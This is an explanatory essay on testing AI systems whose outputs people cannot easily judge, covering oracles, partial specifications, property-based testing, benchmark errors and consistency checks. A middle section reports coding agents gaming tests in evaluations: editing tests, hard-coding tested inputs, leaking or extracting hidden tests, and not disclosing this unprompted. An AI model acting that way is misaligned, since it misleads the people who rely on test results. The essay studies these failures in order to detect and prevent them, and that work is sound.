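# How to test AI systems that people cannot fully understand, with methods available now

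## What a test needs, and what is missing when nobody can judge the output

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and judging the outputs. Engineers test to find faults before users do and to gather evidence that a system is fit for a particular use. This assumes that a person or another program can tell a right output from a wrong one. For many AI systems now in use, nobody can do this reliably, or can afford to do it for more than a fraction of the output.

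Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a trained model, and formal methods researchers try to prove mathematically that a system behaves as required. Neither group can yet do this for a whole large AI system. "Short-term" methods here are therefore those that engineers can use on present systems without full interpretability or a proof about the whole system.

### Input, run and oracle

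*Testing System Intelligence* (Sifakis, 2023) describes the usual way to set up a test. A generator supplies an input, t, and the system under test produces a result, r. A test oracle, which is whatever decides if an output is right, then checks whether a stated condition P(t, r) holds and gives a verdict. The claim that the system satisfies P covers every possible input, but a tester can usually try only some of them. One bad verdict refutes the claim, but even a long series of good ones does not prove it.

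The oracle can be a table of known answers, a rule, a second program or a person. It can accept a faulty output (a false pass) or report an acceptable output as faulty (a false alarm). Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a checker catches 80% of the wrong ones but also flags 4% of the right ones. The checker misses 10 wrong answers and flags 78 answers, 38 of which are right. A stricter setting would typically reduce the false passes and increase the false alarms. Calculating these figures requires knowing which answers were wrong, so a tester without a trustworthy oracle has no direct way to measure how bad the available one is.

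### Weyuker's non-testable programs

Elaine Weyuker's classic paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) calls a program non-testable if no oracle for it exists, or if one exists in principle but takes too much effort to use.

Suppose a program counts the prime numbers below any number the user enters. For 100 the answer is 25, which anyone can confirm with a pencil. For a trillion the program prints 37,607,912,018. The same method would confirm this answer, but a person who examined one number per second would need about 32,000 years. If a fault made the program count a single non-prime, the output would end in 019 instead of 018 and look just as plausible.

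In the other case, no oracle exists at all, because people built the program to find an answer they didn't have. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, quotes a remark by Davis and Weyuker that there would be "no need to write such programs, if the correct answer were known". The survey applies the remark to machine learning in general, which is somewhat too broad. Many learned systems do jobs that people can also do, such as sorting photographs, and the difficulty in testing those systems is not that the correct answer is unknown.

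*Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) instead attributes the problem to randomness, arguing that nobody can specify a learned system's output in advance because the system can behave unpredictably. This argument mixes two separate problems. Randomness means that the same input can give different outputs, so a single run is only a sample, but people may still be able to judge each output. If a model asked to split 91 into two factors answers "7 and 13" once and "13 and 7" another time, multiplication confirms both. The oracle problem is that, for a new input, nobody has a way to tell a good response from a bad one.

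"Non-testable" is also too strong a word. A tester can still try the prime counter on small numbers or, as Weyuker herself suggested, compare it with a separately written program. But the tester cannot confirm that a particular large output is right.

### Three ways a system exceeds human comprehension

People call an AI system "beyond human understanding" in at least three situations, and a different part of the test is missing in each.

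A chess engine's score is an example of an answer that experts cannot check. Given a position, the engine prints a score, such as +0.4 for a slight advantage to White. The best engines are far stronger than any human player, so when a grandmaster disagrees with the score, the grandmaster has probably misjudged the position. Any legal position can serve as an input, and running the engine takes little effort. But testers have no oracle for a single position, although they can still compare the engine's scores for related positions and look for contradictions.

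When a neural network labels photographs as cats or dogs, anyone can judge the answer, but nobody can read the process. The network turns pixels into a label through an enormous calculation using numerical weights adjusted in training, and no line of that calculation corresponds to a rule about ears. This matters even when the labels a tester has checked are right, because the network may mislabel photographs the tester has not tried.

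A tester who can read an ordinary program knows which inputs it treats the same way. If a payment system applies one rule up to 10,000 euros and another above it, a few well-chosen amounts on either side of the boundary can represent millions of others. Testers call this white-box testing. Sifakis explains that two inputs are equivalent for a condition P when both satisfy P or both fail it, so testing one input from each equivalence class is enough, provided that the classes are right. The tester can also report coverage, such as the percentage of the program's branches that the tests exercised.

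Sifakis concluded in 2023 that neural networks allowed only black-box testing, in which the tester sees inputs and outputs and nothing between them. That is too strong, because researchers can read some fragments of some networks, but nobody can yet divide a large network's inputs into classes by reading it. Guessing the classes from outside is risky too. Sifakis points to adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice but that the network mislabels. The system treats two inputs differently even though they look equivalent to the oracle. An unreadable process therefore doesn't prevent a verdict on each output, but it leaves testers without a principled way to choose inputs or a justification for extending a verdict from a tested input to an untested one.

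Self-driving systems show that a test can have one of these two parts without the other. Engineers can write a traffic rule in formal logic, and a program can then check every simulated drive against it, which gives them an oracle. But, as Sifakis notes, they lack a method of sampling driving situations that would adequately cover real roads. He was more pessimistic about language models and judged rigorous testing almost impossible, because nobody can state exactly what relation should hold between a prompt and a good response. He made an exception for restricted parts of language with precise meanings. That exception now covers much of what people ask of these models, especially computer code, where a compiler or automated tests can at least partly check whether the output is correct.

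The remaining situation arises with code, when a competent person could read each piece but there is too much of it. Inputs are available, the runs are ordinary, and an engineer who knows the codebase can serve as the oracle, but most of the output never gets a verdict. This is Weyuker's case of an oracle that takes too much effort to use, except that the effort comes from the amount of code, and no single judgement is especially hard.

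These situations can also occur together. When a network writes thousands of changes for problems harder than its reviewers could solve, the tester is short of all three things.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

The problem of quantity is the easiest to measure, and detailed figures now exist for one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. Productivity was measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product.

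The firm gave the researchers its records for January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, and its logs of AI use. He and colleagues estimated AI's effect on output by comparing each developer's monthly count before and after that developer started using AI, relative to developers whose AI use did not change in the same months. They had only a single company-wide series for code review trends, so those figures describe what happened as AI use grew but do not isolate its effect.

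The company's output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then it labelled roughly 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
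| a human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages alone understate the shift, because the total number of pull requests tripled. If the 89% figure holds for early 2025, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review in those months. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, nine times as many as before. By the same rough arithmetic, people were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before. But the median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. The records do not show whether a silent approval followed a careful reading that found no problems or only a glance.

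Careful review did not get faster either. Among pull requests that received a commented human review, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before the surge, more than 114 at the peak, and still more than 73 in 2026. Overall turnaround recovered because the company sent fewer changes to careful review.

The merge rate and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change both stayed nearly flat. Developers who made AI-labelled changes were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss undetected defects, incidents and how easy the code will be to maintain. They do not conclude that much of the lost human review had been catching very little, though the data do not exclude it. Their caution seems right, because a false pass does not affect these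 measures until someone discovers the fault, and fewer people were looking. The automated reviewer is also an oracle that gives false passes, and researchers have only begun to measure how many faults such reviewers miss.

The estimates also come from one firm, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories. He and colleagues treat them more as an upper bound than as an industry average.

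### Meeting the specification, and having the right one

The company's target also illustrates the old distinction between verification and validation. A specification states what a system must do and must not do. Verification means checking whether the system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether the specification was the right one. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) phrases the validation question as "Did I build (or ask for) the right system?" The company asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer and got them within ten months, which anyone could verify. The count did not reflect the change in who was reading the code, and whether it was a good target is a question of validation.

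The prime counter allows a smaller example. Suppose its specification forgets to exclude the number 1. A program that prints 26 for the primes below 100 then passes verification and fails validation. More tests against the same specification would never reveal the mistake, because the oracle has inherited it. The Institute's document observes that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. It also recommends ordinary unit tests, which are small automated checks of single functions, for AI agents, on the ground that they catch some failures, and warns against relying on them for assurance. (Many specialists, Sifakis among them, keep the word "verification" for reasoning about a model of the whole system. In the wider sense it includes testing.)

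### Building a system so that people can test it

How much a tester can do depends heavily on choices the builders made earlier. Design for testability means making those choices with later testing in mind. A website that asks visitors to click on every picture of a bus is hard to test automatically if it stores only the pictures. If the builders also store a label with each picture, the labels serve as the oracle, and a few lines of code can check every response.

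Software engineers studied what makes a program testable long before large AI models existed. Freedman analysed programs by their observability, roughly how well a tester can see what a component does, and their controllability, roughly how well a tester can steer it into the state that needs checking. He also reports an experiment in which developers built and tested a program faster when they started from a testable specification. *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software* (1982) called for software to be understandable and measurable. To be understandable, the product at each stage had to be structured, concise and self-descriptive.

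A neural network's weights fail that demand, but builders control a good deal around the network. They can record the exact model version and random settings, which makes it easier for a tester to repeat a run. They can also log each action a model takes with a tool, require answers in a format that a program can parse, and have a coding model deliver small changes, each with a stated purpose, instead of one huge change. Testers depend on such measures to find, repeat and compare outputs, even though the measures can't show whether a chess score is right.

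Organisations face a similar choice about their reviewers. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for review coverage and depth as well as for output, to decide in advance which changes can go in without human review, and to track the code that people no longer review. They leave open how much a person must understand before code ships, but audits of human understanding can provide some evidence on that question.

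## Stating what must hold when the right answer is unknown

Nobody can confirm by hand that 37,607,912,018 primes lie below a trillion, but anyone can reject some wrong answers. The count must be a non-negative whole number, and it can't exceed 500 billion because every prime except 2 is odd. A tester who sees −4 or 700 billion can report a fault without knowing the right answer.

Conditions like these make up a partial specification. Every acceptable output must meet them, but they leave much of the system's behaviour undefined. Most have the form of Sifakis's P(t, r), so a program can check them from the input and the result, without a stored answer.

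### From "in order" to a usable specification

Suppose an AI model has written a routine that sorts numbers from smallest to largest, and the lists are too long for anyone to read. The tester first requires that the output be in order, meaning that no item is smaller than the one before it. A routine that always returns an empty list meets this condition, because an empty list has nothing out of order, and so does a routine that always returns 1, 2, 3.

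The tester therefore also requires the output to contain exactly the input's items, including repeats. For the input 3, 1, 3, the output 1, 3 includes every value but is missing a 3. With both conditions, exactly one output passes for any list of numbers, so the tester has specified the right answer without sorting anything. Few tasks can be specified this completely. If the routine sorts customers by age, the two conditions accept any order among customers of the same age. That may be fine, but a user who had already sorted the customers by name may want those of the same age to stay in name order.

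Both conditions are postconditions, because they constrain the result. A fuller specification has other parts as well.

| Kind of condition | Sorting routine | Coding agent that repairs a login page |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition: what must be true before the run | Any two items have a definite order | The code runs, and the reported fault occurs |
| Postcondition: what must be true of the result | The output is in order and has exactly the input's items | The right password lets a user in, and a wrong one does not |
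| Invariant: what must stay true throughout | No item disappears between steps | No user can see another user's data |
| Limit on side effects | The routine leaves other files alone | The agent changes only the login code |
| Limit on how the result is reached | The routine contains no stored answers for particular lists | The agent does not edit the tests or write code that recognises them |

The precondition for sorting prevents false alarms. Many programming languages have a special value for an undefined number, and checking whether it is larger or smaller than another value always returns "false". A list that contains it has no correct order, so unless the specification excludes such lists, the test will report failures that don't indicate a bug.

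The last two rows matter far more for a coding agent than for a sorting routine. A coding agent is a model that can edit files and run commands by itself, so it has many more opportunities to do damage while it works. To check those rows, a tester needs a record of what the agent did as well as the finished code.

### Property-based testing

In a unit test, a programmer writes one input and the output it should give. In property-based testing, the programmer writes the properties and a description of valid inputs. A tool such as QuickCheck (for Haskell) or Hypothesis (for Python) then generates a random input that meets the precondition, runs the system, and checks the properties, often repeating this a hundred times or more. When a property fails, the tool searches for a smaller input that still fails. This step, called shrinking, can leave the programmer with a list of two items to examine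 instead of two hundred.

Suppose a fault makes the sorting routine drop repeated items. If the tool generates lists of five whole numbers between 1 and 100, about 9.7% of the lists contain a repeat, and the chance that 100 lists all miss the fault is about 1 in 26,000. After shrinking, the tool might report the input 1, 1 and the output 1. If the numbers range up to a million, only about 1 list in 100,000 contains a repeat, and a run of 100 lists has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the fault, even though the tests check the same properties. Testers therefore write generators that deliberately produce awkward inputs, such as empty lists, repeats and very large numbers.

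The method doesn't require knowing how the system works inside, so it also applies to a trained model. For a model that summarises company reports, a tester could require that every number in the summary also occurs in the report. A program can check this over thousands of generated reports, and it would catch an invented figure. But it would also flag a summary that sensibly rounds 49.7% to 50%, and accept one that copies every number correctly but assigns the profits to the wrong year.

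### Correct work that a specification rejects

Some of the best figures on false alarms come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and has to change the code to fix it. The model can't see the tests that score its change. Some check that the fault is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three experts.

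In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found material faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on particular details of the implementation. One set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a valid repair that used another name failed.
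- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One original repair had fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests checked all three, but the description given to the model covered only one.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that models had failed, and tests that reject correct work are naturally more common among those. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The same tests can also favour a model that has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled in its written reasoning a parameter from the project's release notes. The hidden tests required this parameter, but the problem description didn't name it.

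OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents with a human supervisor then judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken, while a separate group of engineers, five per task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. Any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter passed would add to that estimate.

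"Broken" tasks include those whose tests were too weak. The best models passed 587 of the public tasks (80.3%). By the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 of those passes were on broken tasks. Some of those solutions may still have been correct, but the engineers identified low-coverage tests, which let incomplete repairs pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark.

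Even mathematics tests can contain many errors, although a mathematics problem usually has one right answer. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

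Specification errors also matter more as systems improve. Suppose 80 of 500 tasks have faulty tests that reject every correct solution. A model that solves 40% of the other 420 fails 332 tasks in total, and the faulty tests account for about a quarter of those failures. A model that solves 95% of the 420 fails 101 in total, and the faulty tests account for almost four-fifths. When a strong system fails a test, the tester should inspect the test as well as the system.

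### Wrong work that a specification accepts

Specification gaming means meeting a specification as written while defeating its purpose. AI researchers often call it reward hacking, because a model can learn it when its training rewards a high score.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in June 2026 that cheating had made one of its main measurements, the time horizon, unusable for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR counts a success as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallows. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

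| How METR scores a detected cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three estimates come from the same runs. When a model cheats, the run doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so scoring the run as a failure or a success means assuming an answer. Discarding the run avoids that assumption but left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR regards none of the three estimates as robust. All three also depend on METR having noticed the cheating, since an undetected cheat counts as a success under every method.

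### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating without judging each run. It uses tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming puzzles, with tests altered by a model. In the "one-off" version, a test that required f(2) to equal 4 might require 5 instead, contrary to the task's description. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5. The researchers told the agents to follow the description, and to stop and explain if the tests contradicted it, so an agent that passes has violated its instructions.

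GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote a special case for the tested input, or counted how many times the test had called a function so that the same input could give two different results. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any text.

Newer models still cheat, at very different rates. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) report a cheating rate of 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) used the altered puzzles and found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. All of these passes used special cases, and 16 of the 55 cheats he analysed were in the agent's first version of the code, written before it had run any tests. The rates can't be used to rank models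 across studies because they depend too much on the tasks and instructions.

Not every pass reveals a violation. Zhong and colleagues checked that the original human repair failed each altered SWE-bench test, but this does not prove that every acceptable repair would fail. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 349 SWE-bench tasks altered in the same style and found that 51 of the altered tests checked behaviour the description never specified. An agent that passes one of those tests has not contradicted the description. Conflicting tests avoid this problem, because no straightforward solution can give two different results for the same input. A low pass rate is also weaker evidence of honesty than a high rate is of cheating, since an agent may have tried to cheat and failed.

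### Rules for writing a specification

A specification should cover how a system behaves as well as what it produces. Ghosh reran the same 60 one-off puzzles with one sentence added to Sonnet's instructions. A sentence forbidding special cases for the tests reduced the number of cheats from 22 to 1, and adding "This session is recorded." instead reduced it to 6. The number of honest passes on the unaltered puzzles did not measurably change. Wording has had less effect on larger tasks. With stricter instructions, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on conflicting puzzles, but only from 66% to 54% on conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

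Giving the agent a permitted way to stop worked better there. When agents could end the task by flagging it for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A specification can also require a final report. In Ghosh's study, Sonnet and Opus cheated 52 times and never volunteered that they had written a special case, but when he asked the agents for a report, they disclosed all 55 cheats in the study. He used ordinary coding tasks and did not train the models to hide anything, so agents may not be as candid in other settings.

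Some checks should stay hidden from the system. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large projects with visible tests for each feature and withheld tests that combined features. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would require both in one query. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference a reward hacking gap, which overstates the case, because an agent that tries and fails to make two features work together produces the same gap. Either way, the hidden tests are useful to a tester because they reveal unfinished software that the visible tests missed.

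Zhong and colleagues found that hiding every test reduced successful cheating to near zero but also reduced honest performance. Read-only tests preserved honest performance but prevented only cheating that involved editing the tests. Hidden tests must be out of the agent's reach, as METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows. Ghosh ran his hidden tests on a copy of the agent's work, made after the agent had stopped, in an environment the agent never saw. The tester should keep particular inputs secret but state every requirement, because many SWE-bench tasks were flawed by hidden tests that checked for unstated requirements.

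Before anyone uses the specification, a second party should look for a bad output that passes and a good output that fails. For "the output is in order", an empty list is a bad output that passes, and it is quick to find. SpecGuard automates part of this work for coding tasks. One AI agent reads the description and writes the intended behaviour in Lean, a language whose proofs a small program can check. This agent does not see the tests, because it could copy their mistakes into the specification. Another agent translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two so that Lean can check whether they contradict each other.

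With GPT-5.6 Sol in all three roles, SpecGuard detected 57.0% of the deliberately altered SWE-bench tasks, wrongly cleared 8.1% and returned "inconclusive" on the rest. A majority vote of five verdicts from the same model, used as an ordinary judge, wrongly cleared 39.8%. But SpecGuard raised false alarms on 6.0% of the unaltered tasks, compared with 2.3% for the judge. People still need to check the formal proofs, because a translation into Lean can miss what the description meant. Biyani and Dvijotham inspected 60 proven conflicts by hand and found that 52 rested on faithful translations.

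The tester can hold back only the tasks with a definite conflict verdict, or also those with an "inconclusive" one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks contain a contradiction. At SpecGuard's rates, holding back only the definite conflicts would send a person 57 contradictory tasks and 54 sound ones. Holding back the inconclusive tasks too would send about 92 contradictory tasks and 216 sound ones. Including the inconclusive tasks makes sense when a contradictory task could do real damage, such as the one in which an agent deleted a security defence to satisfy an altered test.

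### What a pass leaves open

An output that meets a partial specification is free of the faults that the specification rules out, but it may have others. Adding conditions reduces the number of wrong outputs that pass. The tester cannot tell from the specification how many are left, except in cases like the sorted list, where one can prove that only one output meets every condition. The tester also cannot tell from the specification whether its writer forgot a condition or whether the users needed something else.

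The prime counter's conditions are all true, and a program can check them instantly. They rule out −4 and 700 billion, but they allow both the correct count, 37,607,912,018, and 37,607,912,019. To catch an error that small, a tester needs something else, such as the program's answers to related questions.

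## Checking a system's answers against one another

A tester who can't confirm the prime counter's answer for a trillion can also ask it how many primes lie below a trillion and one hundred. Any computer can quickly test the hundred extra numbers one at a time and find that exactly four are prime, so the second answer must be 4 higher than the first. If the program prints 37,607,912,018 and then 37,607,912,021, at least one of the two counts is wrong.

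A consistency check compares a system's answers to related questions and reports a fault when they cannot all be right. It needs at least two runs of the system, whereas most conditions in a partial specification concern only one.

### What a contradiction proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) state the general form of these checks in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Suppose that whenever the inputs x₁, x₂, … satisfy a relation P, the true answers y₁, y₂, … must satisfy a relation Q. (P here relates inputs to one another, whereas Sifakis's P(t, r) relates an input to its result.) The tester picks inputs that satisfy P, collects the system's answers f(x₁), f(x₂), … and checks whether they satisfy Q. If they don't, at least one of them is false, because the true answers satisfy Q.

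| How the questions are related (P) | How the true answers must be related (Q) |
|---|---|
| One asks for the sine of x, the other for the sine of 180° − x | They are equal |
| One asks if a team will win a tournament, the other if it will survive the group stage | The first probability is no higher than the second |
| They ask for the men's 100-metre world record in 2030 and in 2035 | The later time is no slower |

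A tester can check a system's answers against one another without knowing any of the true answers, but the check doesn't show which answer is wrong. It can sometimes put a lower limit on the error. If two questions have the same true answer and the system's answers differ by 0.6, at least one answer is off by 0.3 or more.

These checks depend on P really implying Q. Fluri and colleagues mostly chose relations that hold without exception, so that every violation would be an error. Checking looser relations can reveal more errors, but it also produces false alarms that someone has to sort out.

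### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers have used such relations for decades. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, observed that testers usually do nothing more with a test once the program has passed it. They proposed using each passed test, now called the source test, to build follow-up tests.

One of their examples is a program that finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part it still has to search. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and the number 25, a faulty version correctly returns position 6. The tester then asks for the two neighbours, 18 and 40, which must be at positions 5 and 7. The program finds neither, because it skips one item too many whenever it moves to the upper half.

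Another of their programs solves simultaneous equations. Substituting its solution back into the equations confirms that the solution is correct. But when the tester swaps the order of two equations, which cannot affect the solution, the program reports that no solution exists. No check of the first answer alone could have revealed this fault.

A rule saying how the output must change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a known way is a metamorphic relation. Chen, Kuo and colleagues, in *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (2004), illustrate it with the sine function. A program returns 0.8415 for 57.3°, and the tester has no table of sines to check this against. The sine of x equals the sine of 180° − x, so the tester runs the program again on 122.7° and gets 0.8402. The two results should be equal, so the program is faulty. (The first result was in fact right to four decimal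 places, but the comparison alone can't show that.)

They also describe a faulty sine program that gave correct results for all five well-known angles they tried. When they applied ten metamorphic relations to the same angles, 25 of the 50 comparisons revealed the fault. Some relations revealed it at four of the five angles and others at none.

Chen, Kuo and colleagues suggest why some relations reveal more faults than others. Suppose a program finds the shortest route between two points on a map. Renaming the junctions doesn't change the shortest distance, and on a map without one-way streets, neither does swapping the start and the destination. In their experiments, swapping revealed more faults than renaming. After a renaming, the program searches in much the same sequence as before and tends to repeat its mistake, but after a swap it has to search from the other end. They therefore advise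 testers to prefer relations that make the second run as different as possible from the first.

In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (2014), Liu, Kuo and colleagues planted faults in five Java programs and asked university students to devise relations. The training and the exercise fit into a single day. A small number of diverse relations detected about as many faults as an oracle that had the correct outputs. But the programs were modest and had carefully written specifications, and the students already understood the algorithms. Good relations are much harder to find for a system whose subject the tester barely understands.

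### Chess positions with the same value

Fluri and colleagues applied the method to chess engines. Lan and colleagues had already exposed errors in Go programs in 2022 by comparing positions, but they relied on a human or a stronger program to decide which positions were equivalent. Fluri and colleagues wanted checks that would still work when no better judge exists, and in chess the rules of the game are enough to provide them.

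They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). Their four checks compare positions that should have the same or nearly the same rating.

| Rule | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
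| Playing the engine's own recommended move changes almost nothing | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move changes nothing | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Giving White's set-up to Black, and Black's to White, changes nothing | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

The small differences are weak evidence of a fault. A rating is an estimate, and even a good engine should become slightly more certain after a recommended move, because the game is then closer to its end. The last column is more serious because it includes about 180 rotated or reflected positions in which at least one rating was wrong by more than 0.25 on a 2-unit scale.

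Errors of this size can lose games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move gave White a chance to checkmate. A novice could see that the two estimates contradict each other without knowing which move Black should have played.

More computation reduced violations, but less than proportionally. When Fluri and colleagues let Leela search eight times as many positions before giving a rating (3,200 instead of 400), violations fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

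They also used a genetic algorithm to search for violations instead of sampling positions at random. The algorithm favours the positions with the largest contradictions, alters and recombines them, and repeats the process. On rotated and reflected boards, with Leela searching 1,600 positions, its evaluations differed by more than 0.75 for 0.09% of the positions from the first run, compared with 0.01% of the random ones. But they differed by more than 0.05 for only 8.9% of the positions from that run, compared with 15.0% of the random ones. Such a search is useful for finding severe, rare errors, but its results are a poor guide to how often the engine errs in ordinary play.

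The same approach works for decisions on which people disagree. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to grant bail. They then changed the records, for example by adding earlier crimes. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused a suspect bail but granted it when the same suspect's record was worse. A tester can see that something is wrong with those decisions without having a view on who deserves bail.

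### Treating forecasts as prices

A forecast is another answer that nobody can check when it is made, because the event hasn't happened yet. Forecasts must still be consistent with the laws of probability, but requiring exact consistency is too strict a test. If a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 51% chance of not happening, its forecasts are inconsistent, but few users would mind.

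*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses an arbitrage metric to measure how serious a contradiction between forecasts is. It treats the forecasts as prices in a betting market and calculates the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them.

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The trader replaces these with consistent prices, p for the event and 1 − p for its negation. Under the market's rules, the trader earns the natural logarithm (ln) of the new price divided by the old one on a statement that turns out true. On a statement that turns out false, the same formula applies to 1 minus each price. The total profit is then:

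- if the event happens, ln(p / 0.5) + ln(p / 0.4) = ln(p² / 0.20)
- if it doesn't happen, ln((1 − p) / 0.5) + ln((1 − p) / 0.6) = ln((1 − p)² / 0.30)

Raising p increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. That happens at p ≈ 0.449, where both are about 0.01. For any forecasts a and b of an event and its negation, the violation is

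V(a, b) = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)),

which is zero exactly when a and b add up to 1.

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 give a violation of about 0.0001. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 0.1 more than 1, and forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.1 less, but the second pair's violation is about 0.057, more than five times the first pair's. That seems right, since a user would usually care more whether a risk is 1% or 11% than whether it is 50% or 60%. The metric also puts different kinds of contradiction on one scale, so a tester can add them up. Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed more than half of its negation checks.

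### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues could test this because they used questions whose outcomes became known between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. They then calculated the correlation between each kind of inconsistency and inaccuracy across their forecasters, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relationship.

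| Check | Requirement | Correlation, questions from prediction sites | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same question, same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
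| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did well on both sets of questions, so its high figures are less likely to be due to luck. The negation check was useful on only one set. It was misleading on the other, because the more consistent forecasters there tended to be slightly less accurate.

Part of the relationship exists because better models are better at both consistency and forecasting. Errors on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined figures for consistency. A second, statistical measure of inconsistency correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested a limited selection of forecasters and that later ones may not follow the same pattern.

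The conditional check may work well because it is harder to pass by accident. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks, even though its answers carry no information. It fails the conditional check, which requires the probability of A and B both happening to equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A. The forecaster answers 50% for both happening, but its other two answers multiply to 25%.

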